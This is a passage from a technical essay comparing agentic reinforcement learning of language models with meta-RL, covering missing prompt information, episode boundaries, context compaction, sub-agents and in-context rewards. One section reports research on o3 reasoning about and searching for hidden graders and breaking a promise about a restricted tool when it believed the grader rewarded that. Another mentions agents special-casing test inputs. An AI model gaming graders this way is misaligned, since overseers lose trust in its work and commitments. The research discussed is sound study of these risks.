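The argument shows that adaptation would help on new tasks, but not that training produces it. In a training pool, each bug report usually belongs to a single repository and a single set of tests. An agent that had memorized the pool could therefore identify the whole task from the prompt, and H(M | prompt) would be zero for the training tasks. In RL², however, every trial starts the same way, so the agent has to explore even when the machine or maze comes from its training set.

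How much this matters depends on how often tasks are repeated. An agent that sees each prompt in only one or two updates has little chance to memorize it, so a training task is almost as unfamiliar as a new one, and the outer loop can reinforce commands that uncover useful facts. If developers repeat a small pool of tasks many times, the agent has more opportunity to learn the answers instead.

### What agents do when a prompt leaves something out

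Several recent studies delete information from prompts without changing the grader. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Scale AI, does this with office work, coding and tool-use tasks. It removes one or two pieces of information from each prompt, runs several attempts and classifies the altered prompt by the results. A prompt is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if the outcomes vary but some attempts succeed, and *benign* if the agent reliably infers what is missing.

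Of 233 altered office prompts, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. The other 18 had become different tasks that the agents could complete. These proportions partly reflect the design, because Pu and colleagues favoured information that was important and hard to guess.

Pu and colleagues took 100 tool-use prompts that Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve, and altered them so that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the altered prompts within three attempts, compared with 100% of the originals. Its success rate rose to 78% when it had a tool for asking a simulated user about the missing information.

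Agents' performance fell less on coding tasks than on tool-use tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96% to 79%, and the tool for asking questions did not help it, as it used the tool in only 11% of attempts. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and rose from 69% to 91%. The drop may have been smaller on coding tasks because a repository can contain clues that replace part of the prompt, but the coding set also had fewer outcome-critical prompts.

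Asking the user a question is an exploratory action with a downside, like the first pull of arm 2. Pu and colleagues varied the size of that downside through the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. When it asked fewer questions, it gained less overall but more per question. So the model adjusts how much information it seeks, though here it had instructions on how readily to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a related benchmark, HiL-Bench, which penalizes both unnecessary questions and failures to ask when the agent needs help.

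Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separate the effects of different gaps in the instructions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version gives full instructions, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. "Context" covers information such as which data source to use, and "constraints" cover permitted actions and access rules. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. They counted a task as completed if the agent did the required work, and as a success if the agent also obeyed the original constraints.

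| Instructions | Completed | Succeeded | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

When the context was ambiguous, agents used 69% more tokens than with full instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used some of these tokens to find and compare possible data sources, as we would expect if they were trying to resolve the uncertainty, but they usually did not succeed. The figures for unclear goals are harder to interpret because nobody answered the agents' questions, so some runs counted as failures when the agent had reasonably stopped to ask.

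When constraints were missing, agents finished the work as often as before but never succeeded. This is partly due to the test's design, since an agent fails for breaking a restriction even if it doesn't know about it. But the result also shows that an agent can fail without seeing any sign of trouble. There was no error message to investigate, and agents seldom asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers to the agents' questions would have raised the success rate only to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked questions in roughly 4% of these runs.

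Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows how much RL contributed to the agents' behaviour. They do show that ordinary prompts contain a lot of information that these agents could not recover by exploring. Good performance with full instructions is therefore poor evidence that an agent can identify a task for itself.

### Inferring what the grader rewards

An agent in training can't see the grader, but every weight update depends on it. Over thousands of tasks, the agent could learn what graders tend to check and apply it to new tasks. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, have looked for signs of this in OpenAI's o3 model.

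In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya study checkpoints from part of o3's RL training, before any safety training. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. For example, the model might consider which hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

Metagaming, as detected by a monitoring model, became more common during training, both on difficult engineering tasks and on tests of alignment. In one test, the trained model's reasoning covered a growing range of hypotheses about what the environment rewarded. In an impossible coding task, 62.1% of samples contained metagaming by the end of this stage of training. The trained model sometimes searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because metagaming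 also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

This looks like inference about a hidden reward function, but the inference can be poor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may correctly recognize an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

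A model's written reasoning also doesn't establish whether its beliefs about the grader affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing those beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers loops. The other set reverses these preferences. If the two copies then write different code, the direction of the difference shows which authority the model follows. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs about the grader change behaviour.

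The tendency to follow the grader increased from early to late checkpoints of o3's RL training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference stayed small. The effect also extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model promised not to use a restricted tool and then needed it to finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

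This is good evidence that RL made o3 more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. However, Højmark and colleagues created those beliefs by changing the weights, whereas a meta-RL agent has to form them from evidence within a trial. One of their examples comes closer to that. They asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number and included what looked like stray metadata from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model inferred that it should give an even number and answered 4. It followed evidence about the reward in its context instead of the stated goal, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

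### Does enough stay hidden?

The case for the analogy is that a prompt rarely specifies the task completely. A bug report doesn't give the cause of the bug, and the cause differs between repositories, so an agent does better if it investigates before it edits. Training on many repositories rewards methods of investigation that work across them, which is what an outer loop is supposed to do. The agent also has less information about the reward function than in RL², where it receives the reward for every step. The o3 experiments suggest that RL can make a model more attentive to the reward function.

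However, an agent can discover most facts about its environment with little effort. Pulling arm 2 first lowered the expected reward of that pull by 0.05, so the agent had to weigh the loss against what it might learn. Reading a configuration file, by contrast, usually takes a few tokens and gives the agent the answer. To read the file and follow it, the agent needs good comprehension, which pretraining can supply, but it doesn't need to have learned how to balance exploration against reward. The randomized tool names in *K2-Horizon* require even less discovery because they come with descriptions, so this variation in training tasks is closer to multi-task RL.

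By contrast, the agent often has no action that would reveal the grader. It must then rely on assumptions about graders that the outer loop has put into its weights. Even if those assumptions are accurate, using them is not adaptation to the current task. An agent can adapt to its grader only when the rollout contains information about it, such as visible tests, an earlier file in the required format or an answer from the user.

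On balance, agentic RL contains a hidden-task problem, though it is usually milder than the label "meta-RL" implies. The agent can often inspect the hidden environment easily, and it can often predict from the goal what the grader will reward, even though the grader is difficult to inspect. The comparison with meta-RL is strongest for tasks such as debugging an unfamiliar system, where the agent has to choose between tests that are informative but use a lot of time or other resources. It is weakest for tasks whose prompt contains everything the agent needs.

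In the log-file example, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the summary that the grader accepts, and no command it runs can improve that chance. If it could see its score, keep its memory and submit again, the first score would show which summary the grader accepts, and the second submission would always succeed.

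## Where an episode ends and what the agent carries over

A second submission helps a language agent only if the agent retains information from the first. Whether agentic RL carries information from one episode to the next depends on what we call an episode. We could call a whole rollout one episode. The training system wipes the context after each rollout, so every trial would then contain only one episode. We could also call the rollout a trial and each failed attempt within it an episode.

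### The rollout as an episode

Counting a rollout as one episode is the more literal choice. It fits Zhang and colleagues' formulation, in which a rollout is one run through a POMDP.

On this view, the parallel rollouts on a prompt share a task, but the agent can't carry what it learns in one rollout over to another. Suppose one of eight rollouts traces a bug to its cause but runs out of steps before fixing it. It scores 0, although its findings might have helped in the other seven. If any of the others passes, the update makes the choices in this rollout less likely. The agent gets no reward for gathering information that would help only in a later attempt.

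Often the agent never attempts the same task again. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its own coding model without training on the same prompt twice. Cursor's system can load new weights while a rollout is still running, but training compares scores within a group of rollouts and can't do so until the whole group has finished. The new weights therefore contain nothing learned from the unfinished group's attempts to fix its bug.

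On the two-armed machine, an agent that forgets loses more reward as the number of pulls grows. If eight copies of an agent each pull once and then forget, the best policy is to pull arm 1 every time, for an expected total of 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. A single agent that remembered all eight pulls could try arm 2 once, then use arm 2 for the other seven pulls if it paid and arm 1 if it didn't. This rule would earn 0.55 + 7 × 0.695 ≈ 5.4 on average.

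Meta-RL researchers call generalization *zero-shot* if the agent must perform a new task without any data from it, and *few-shot* if the agent can first learn from a few episodes of the task. If a rollout is an episode, a language agent has no earlier episodes to learn from, but it isn't strictly zero-shot because it collects data during the rollout. For example, an agent that reads the configuration file before repairing a server has adapted to the task within its only episode.

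A trial with only one episode can also require a lot of adaptation. An agent that searches an unfamiliar maze once must still remember which corridors it has tried, and some of AdA's training trials had just one episode. Meta-RL is therefore still possible under this mapping, but the agent can't learn to gather information that becomes useful only after the rollout ends.

### The rollout as a trial

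Suppose the agent edits a function, runs the tests, sees two failures, edits the function again and passes. We could call this a trial of two episodes. The task stays the same, and the context holds the first attempt while the agent makes the second, as the hidden state does in RL². Training also scores the sequence as a whole. But the match is weaker at the boundary between attempts.

In RL², each episode begins from a fresh starting state, so only the agent's memory carries over. In a sandbox, the second attempt begins where the first one stopped. Cursor defines the result of a rollout as the final state of the environment, and every earlier edit may have contributed to that state. Progress can therefore accumulate in the files even if the agent has learned nothing. An agent that forgot everything after each test run could still fix one failing test at a time until none remained. So improvement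 from the first attempt to the fifth is weaker evidence of learning than it would be in RL². The agent can restore the original files and start again, but it has to decide to do so, and it can't undo everything.

The two procedures also differ in who ends an attempt. In RL², the environment ends each episode, and the designer fixes the number of episodes in advance. A language agent decides when to run the tests and whether to continue from a failure or start over. Three edits followed by a test run could count as one attempt or three. The designer sets only an overall limit. For example, *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) allows its agent 100 steps on web-research tasks and 200 on software tasks, and lets it stop earlier by calling a "finish" tool.

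An RL² agent also receives a termination flag when an episode ends. A language agent has no general equivalent. An exit code shows that a command has finished, which happens many times within one attempt, and a failed test doesn't send the agent back to the start. The missing flag probably matters less than the missing reset, since the agent can read in a log that its repair didn't work. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of the hidden state at each episode boundary and found no improvement, so their network, which still received the flag, evidently didn't need a special memory mechanism to separate episodes.

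The remaining difference is how early failures affect the return. In the RL² maze, every step of the first search lowers the agent's training return. In a coding rollout with a pass-or-fail score, the agent can fail its own tests ten times and still receive the full reward of 1 if the final version passes.

### When only the last attempt counts

Meta-RL has a version in which early failures are free. Beck and colleagues cover both cases with one objective. Let a trial have H episodes, numbered from 0 to H − 1, and let G(τₕ) be the return of episode h. The outer loop maximizes

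J = E[ G(τ_K) + G(τ_{K+1}) + … + G(τ_{H−1}) ]

where E averages over tasks and over what happens in each trial. The number K, called the *shot*, is the number of episodes at the start that don't count. During these episodes, the agent can explore without paying for poor results.

RL² sets K = 0, so every episode counts toward the objective, and it discounts rewards over the whole trial. The simplest form of MAML, the method that adapts by changing weights, has K = 1 and H = 2, so it uses one episode to adapt and is scored on the next. Scoring only the final attempt corresponds to K = H − 1, which leaves a single term, E[ G(τ_{H−1}) ].

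*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced E-RL², a variant of RL² that still shows the network every reward during the trial but sets the rewards from the exploration episodes to zero when it updates the weights. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) notes that this keeps negative rewards in those episodes from discouraging exploration, and calls the case where only the last episode's reward counts "final-episode-reward" meta-RL.

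Suppose the agent gets two pulls on the two-armed machine, and the first is exploration whose reward doesn't count. The advantage of trying arm 2 first then rises from 0.045 to 0.095, because arm 2's lower expected reward on the first pull is no longer counted.

The two objectives can train opposite behaviour. If a fraction g of the machines are good, trying arm 2 first gives the second pull an expected reward of 0.52 + 0.35g, which is more than arm 1's 0.6 when g is above 23%. When both pulls count, trying arm 2 first gives a higher expected total only if g is above 46%. If a third of the machines are good, an agent scored only on the last pull should try arm 2 first, while an RL² agent, which is scored on both pulls, should pull arm 1 twice.

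If we treat the rollout as a trial, scoring only the final state resembles final-episode-reward meta-RL more than it resembles RL². The resemblance would be closer if the environment reset before the last attempt. In E-RL², an agent could damage its environment during an episode whose reward doesn't count, then start the next episode in a clean environment. But a coding agent that deletes a file it can't restore may fail the final tests. Damage it does while exploring can lower its score unless it can undo the damage or the grader doesn't check for it. The coding agent also chooses how long to explore, whereas E-RL² fixes K.

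Developers often make early failures cost something anyway. Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows with the agent's effort x, a weighted combination of tokens, tool calls and turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve, which rises ever more slowly. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, a failed attempt that uses 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty at the start of a rollout, but only 0.72 if the agent has already used 15 units. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy tasks but still think for a long time on hard ones. Cursor also penalises some behaviour during the rollout, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

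Such penalties place the objective between free exploration and RL². They count the time a failed attempt takes against the agent, but usually not the failure itself. Suppose that on the two-armed machine only the last pull earned a reward and the agent could skip the first. It should still try arm 2 first unless the penalty for that pull exceeded 0.095.

Qu, Yang and colleagues, in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, treat even smaller units, blocks of a single reasoning trace, as episodes. They evaluate the trace by its cumulative regret. In training, they add a bonus to the final reward for how much each block improves the accuracy of the final answer.

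### Compaction

So far we have assumed that the context lasts for the whole rollout, but long tasks now often outgrow it. In *context compaction*, once the context reaches a set length, the software around the model requests a summary of the work so far and discards most of the old text. The model then continues from the summary.

In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe an early version of Cursor's model that was asked to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. The model worked for 170 turns and at one point summarized more than 100,000 tokens of history in about 1,000. The summary listed what the model had built, which errors it had fixed and what was still broken. It also included suggestions for "the next assistant", which was the same model with a shorter context.

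Compaction does almost the opposite of what happens between two episodes in RL², where the environment resets and the memory stays.

| Boundary | Task | Environment | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between episodes in RL² | Same | Reset | Kept |
| Between trials in RL² | New | Reset | Wiped |
| Between attempts within a rollout | Same | Kept | Kept |
| Between rollouts on one prompt | Same | Reset | Wiped |
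| At a compaction | Same | Kept | Replaced by a summary |

An episode therefore continues through a compaction, but training may or may not assign credit across it. If a good summary leads to a successful repair 80 steps later, does the outer loop make such summaries more likely?

In Cursor's training, a rollout can consist of several stretches of text linked by summaries, and the final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Summaries that lose vital information tend to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. On hard software tasks, Cassano and Rush found that the trained summaries caused half as much error as summaries from a carefully designed prompt and used a fifth of the tokens.

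Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *CompactionRL*, a method used in training GLM-5.2. To test how much the summaries matter, they first kept the working agent fixed and changed only the model that summarized for it. Success on repository repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then trained one model to both act and summarize, giving the final reward to its actions and its summaries. They also corrected for how far each stretch of work was from the end of the task. The larger of their two models reached 66.4% on repository repairs, 6.6 points above the same model with compaction before this training. That gain includes the ordinary benefits of RL on coding tasks, so we can't tell how much came from rewarding the summaries.

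Li and colleagues train on one rollout per prompt to avoid waiting for the slowest rollout in a group, so their method doesn't even have a group that we could call a trial.

Credit that crosses a compaction can still be imprecise. If a rollout contains three summaries and fails because the second one left out a file path, a shared final reward penalizes all three. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a reward for each summary. After a compaction, they compare the probabilities the model gives to its next actions with those it would give with the full history in context. The smaller the difference, the higher the summary's reward. They also train the model to bring the probabilities of its later actions closer to the full-history ones. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised success by 4.6 percentage points on web research and 4.3 on software repair, compared with training on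 the task reward alone. This is better evidence that summaries benefit from their own training signal than the CompactionRL result, because both versions used RL with compaction.

In other systems, credit stops at the boundary or reaches only one side of it, so an agent can carry information across a boundary without having been rewarded for doing so in training. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method, ReSum, that trains the agent's actions but not its summarizer, and others that train only the part that manages the context. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a separate summarizer to reconstruct masked parts of agents' histories, but doesn't train the agent that later uses the summaries. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) lets the model decide when to compact, using a written list of conditions, but adds no training. *Reasoning Cache* combines RL over short horizons with repeated summarization,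 which lets a model continue for about ten times the length it saw in training.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in one task. This implies that compaction was part of the training, but it doesn't establish whether training assigned credit to the summaries themselves.

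When credit crosses a compaction boundary, agentic RL becomes more like RL² in one respect. An RL² network has to learn what to keep in its hidden state. A language agent whose context holds its whole history doesn't have to choose what to keep. Once it has to compress that history, and the final score depends on how well it does so, the outer loop also trains it to select what to remember. But the agent still uses what it remembers for the same task, and the published experiments involve few compactions. Jiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both allow at most three per rollout.

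### Memory files

Agents can also keep information outside the context by writing it to a file. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what agents retain when forced to compact their context often. At the lowest threshold, 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted an average of 15 to 28 times per run. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, scores barely changed between thresholds of 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, where the goal is fixed and the agent's progress stays on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out.

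Rules that existed only in the context fared worse. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

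These tests used finished models, so they don't show whether training caused the pattern. But if the reward depended only on the final state, the outer loop would do little to correct it. Remembering which function is broken raises the score, while remembering a rule that the grader doesn't check may not. How the context is compacted also matters. Jiang and colleagues keep the original instructions in the context after every compaction, whereas in Li and colleagues' method, the user's instructions remain only if the summary restates them.

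Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This worked no better than ordinary summaries for any model, and one model did worse with it on a test of reproducing research papers. So a complete record helps little unless the agent consults it well.

An agent gets credit for writing a useful note to a memory file only if it reads the note before the rollout ends. Writing a note is a tool call like any other, so if the agent writes one at step 20 and uses it at step 200, the final reward covers both steps. When the rollout ends, the training system discards the sandbox along with the note. The outer loop can therefore teach an agent to write notes for use within a task, but it doesn't reward notes that would help only with the next task.

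### Sub-agents

A main agent can also give part of its work to *sub-agents*, which are copies or versions of a model with their own contexts. Each sub-agent starts with the main agent's instructions but not its memory, and the main agent normally sees only the report that comes back.

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained a main agent, or orchestrator, to do this. Moonshot froze the sub-agents' weights and left their actions out of the training objective. The orchestrator receives their reports as observations, like the output of a shell command. Its decisions to create sub-agents and the instructions it gives them therefore receive credit, but the sub-agents' own actions don't. Moonshot chose this because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did.

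This arrangement can look more like a meta-RL trial than an ordinary rollout does. An orchestrator could have one sub-agent test a possible cause of a bug, read its report, and then have another test a different cause. The orchestrator keeps the reports even though the sub-agents retain nothing from their attempts, and its reward depends on how well it uses those reports. If each sub-agent also started with a fresh copy of the project, the project would reset between attempts, which doesn't happen in an ordinary rollout.

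Moonshot's training also changes how much of the step limit a failed attempt uses. The limit applies to *critical steps*, which count only the longest-running sub-agent in each parallel group. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the group adds 30 to the count instead of 52. Two short failures therefore add nothing to the count if a longer attempt is running beside them. Early in training, the orchestrator also gets extra reward for creating sub-agents and for the share of subtasks they finish, but Moonshot gradually reduces both bonuses to zero.

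It is unclear how common such training is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial system, Kimi K2.5, whose developer disclosed training the orchestrator with RL. Anthropic's Claude Code also offers sub-agents, but the survey does not treat this as evidence that Anthropic used RL to train its models to direct them.

### Sessions that span many contexts

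A session can outlast one context in two ways. In a single long task, such as the *Doom* example, the agent passes through many contexts before it receives one final score. If the developer trains with compaction, credit from that score can reach back to the first context. A user may also return the next day with a new request in the same project. The agent then has a fresh context, perhaps with a memory file from the day before, and works in an environment it has already changed.

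From the user's side, these sessions look like a trial in the RL² sense, because the project stays the same and what the agent learns on Monday can help it on Tuesday. None of the training methods described here gives Monday's rollout credit for Tuesday's result. To train an agent to carry knowledge between sessions, a developer would have to extend the objective over several sessions, much as ORBIT and the related method LaMer extend it over several episodes. Otherwise, an agent that spends an extra ten minutes on Monday documenting how the project works gets no extra reward in training, and under a length penalty like Cursor's it scores slightly worse.

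## Reward the agent sees and reward it does not see

An agent that remembers its earlier attempts still can't learn which ones worked unless it sees their results. In RL², Duan and colleagues use the reward in the outer loop to update the weights and in the inner loop as an input to the network. Agentic RL usually uses the reward only in the outer loop, because the score arrives after the agent has stopped.

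### An invisible payout

On the two-armed machine, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.6, and arm 2's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. Trying arm 2 first earned an average reward of 1.245 over two pulls.

Suppose the machine now pays into a sealed box. After pulling arm 2, the agent remembers the pull but has learned nothing about how much the arm pays. Its best second pull is arm 1, for an expected total of 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15, which is less than the 1.2 it would earn by pulling arm 1 twice. The outer loop still receives every payout, and it will correctly train the agent not to explore.

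Suppose the machine also has a light that is meant to come on when the arm pays, but is right only with probability a. An agent that tries arm 2 first, stays with it if the light comes on, and otherwise switches to arm 1 can expect a total of 1.005 + 0.24a. This exceeds the 1.2 it would expect from sticking to arm 1 only if the light is right more than 81% of the time. The expected total is 1.22 if the light is right 90% of the time. At 70% it is 1.17, so the agent should stick to arm 1 even though the light would give it some information about the machine.

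A surrogate signal therefore has to be accurate enough to justify the effort of obtaining it. A coding agent can often run a test with little effort, so a much less accurate signal can be worth having.

### When tests stand in for the score

Let R be the final reward, either 1 or 0, and let Z be the feedback that the agent observes. Their relationship can take three forms:

- *Z determines R.* The grader reruns exactly the tests that the agent can run, so the agent can find out its score before it submits.
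- *Z is a noisy proxy for R.* The visible tests cover some of what the grader checks. A pass makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.
- *Z carries no information about R.* A code formatter approves the layout of a file, for example, while the grader checks only what the program does. Then P(R = 1 | Z) = P(R = 1).

Feedback of the last kind can still be useful. A list of files may show the agent where to look next, even though it doesn't indicate whether the current repair is correct.

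The proxy case is probably the most common in coding. Suppose a repair is right with probability 0.5. The visible tests always pass if it is right, and they pass 40% of the time if it is wrong. After a pass, the probability that the repair is right is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

A failed test proves that the repair is wrong. If the agent then writes one new repair, which is again right with probability 0.5, its chance of success rises from 50% to 65%. If it keeps writing new repairs until one passes, it succeeds 71% of the time. More attempts can't raise that rate, because some wrong repairs also pass the tests. An agent that saw its real score and could resubmit would eventually succeed every time.

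Different tests would help more than further attempts. A second set with the same error rate but independent errors would raise the probability after passing both sets to 0.86, while rerunning the first set would not change it.

The 40% depends on the kind of wrong repairs the agent writes as well as on the tests. An agent can pass a test without fixing the bug by adding a special case for the test's exact input. If 90% of its wrong repairs pass, a pass raises the probability of success only from 0.5 to 0.53. So an agent that gets better at passing visible tests may end up with less reliable evidence about its own work. The outer loop discourages such special cases only if the grader catches them.

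The bandit's evidence is noisy too, since a good arm sometimes gives no reward. But the rewards the agent sees there are the same ones the outer loop adds up. The outer loop doesn't count passing visible tests, so a coding agent can pass them at every step and still score 0.

### Meta-RL with no reward after training

Classical meta-RL includes a setting that resembles the training of language-model agents more closely than RL² does. Beck and colleagues describe agents that receive rewards during training but none afterwards. In their example, a company that makes robot cooks fits a few laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture. The outer loop computes the reward from these sensors. Customers' kitchens don't have them, so many methods remove the reward from the inner loop.

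An inner loop that does not see the reward can still learn to increase it by pursuing things that correlate with it. A robot might learn to press less hard when it hears scraping, even though it receives no score in the kitchen. Some methods for agents that adapt their weights replace the missing reward with a learned estimate of how good an action was. A language model's judgement of its own draft before submitting it plays a similar role.

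This match is limited because, as Beck and colleagues point out, such methods assume the agent doesn't need rewards to identify its task. Only the dynamics vary between tasks, so the robot has to learn the layout of each kitchen but not a new definition of damage. In agentic RL, the reward function varies too, since every task has its own tests or rubric. The prompt makes up for much of this by stating the goal, though this works better for the blue jacket than for the report on bees.

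Beck and colleagues also cover agents that get frequent rewards in training and only occasional ones in use. Agentic RL is almost the opposite, since the outer loop may get a single number per rollout while the agent reads thousands of lines of output. From that output, the agent can learn more about why a repair failed than it would from the reward, but less about whether the grader will accept the repair.

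An agent trained over several episodes can learn its score without being shown it. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) end a LaMer trial as soon as one episode succeeds, so an agent that reaches a second episode could infer from that alone that the first one failed. The agent can't make this inference in ordinary RL, where rollouts are independent.

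### Can language models use a reward they see?

If developers did put the score into the context, a language model might not make good use of it. Bandits are a simple test.

An RL² network learns during training to use the payouts. On five-armed machines with 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 78.0 for UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has tried less often.

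Language models without such training did much worse at first. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. The prompt contained every earlier choice and reward, or a summary of them. In more than 60% of the 500-choice runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again.

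Only one of the tested combinations of model and prompt explored satisfactorily. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a history that other software had condensed into an average reward for each button. When GPT-4 received the raw history instead, 12% of its runs had a second half in which it never chose the best button, compared with 3% when it received the averages. The rewards were in the context in both cases, but the model needed help to use them to decide.

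These models are now old, and newer results differ. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three newer models on a three-armed bandit with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. When the arms had random strings for names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB1.

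Then they gave the arms misleading names, calling the worst one "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". In the plain bandit version of the task, regret rose to 0.27 for Gemini and to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, whose regret had been 0.16 with random names. Rewards in this comparison had no random variation, so pulling each arm once would have been enough to find the best one. Qwen3-32B evidently relied so heavily on the names that it often didn't try each arm.

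Whether rewards were positive or negative also affected how much the models explored. Austin and colleagues lowered every arm's average reward by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored much more. They seem to have compared the rewards with a prior expectation of what a good reward looks like, probably from pretraining. An RL² network can learn the usual scale of rewards from its task distribution, whereas these models had to infer it without that training.

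Models still differ when feedback is given in words. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models, without step-by-step reasoning, on bandits described entirely in language. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 37.5% of the time.

### Scores for whole attempts

A coding agent would see a score for a whole attempt instead of a single pull of a bandit's arm. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models such scores on several kinds of task. After each attempt, they added the model's response and a number labelled "Reward" to the prompt, then asked the model to try again.

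One of their tasks is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once within 50 attempts. It solved 49% when it sampled answers independently and 47% when it criticized its own answers in words. Reflexion, which has the model write a reflection on each attempt after seeing the score, reached 44%.

Numbers therefore worked better than verbal feedback here, but GPT-4.1 produced the numbers itself by rating each step of its solution from 0 to 3 under a different prompt. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct. Because the rewards contained no outside information about the task, the gain shows that the model could use its own judgements as a surrogate signal, not that it could discover an unknown reward function.

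Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. The scores kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent sampling and Reflexion soon levelled off. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so it must have used information in the scores.

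In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), the feedback is a sentence telling the model whether its answer was correct. The models sort short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into as many as 150 categories. They see their earlier guesses and the feedback on them, but never the right answers. On the banking questions, which have 77 categories, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

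Almost all of the improvement disappeared when Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the feedback. The improvement therefore depended on the reward, but the model didn't use it entirely on its own. In the most successful versions, the surrounding software kept correct guesses in the context and discarded wrong ones, so the model could succeed by imitating what remained. When the software kept every guess, the models didn't learn effectively. They did better when each prompt included a random selection of past guesses, right and wrong, but still worse than with correct guesses alone.

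### The reward or the rest of the transcript?

We can test whether a model uses the reward itself by keeping the earlier attempts the same and changing only their scores. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* with programming problems, where the score was the share of unit tests passed. They gave six models five earlier attempts at each problem, with scores that were true, reversed or random.

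In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, seeing the earlier attempts with true scores didn't help. In 133 it helped, but reversed or random scores worked at least as well. True scores beat both kinds of false score in only 14. These counts probably understate the effect of the reward a little, because ties count as insensitivity to the reward, and a model that fully solves a problem under every condition will tie.

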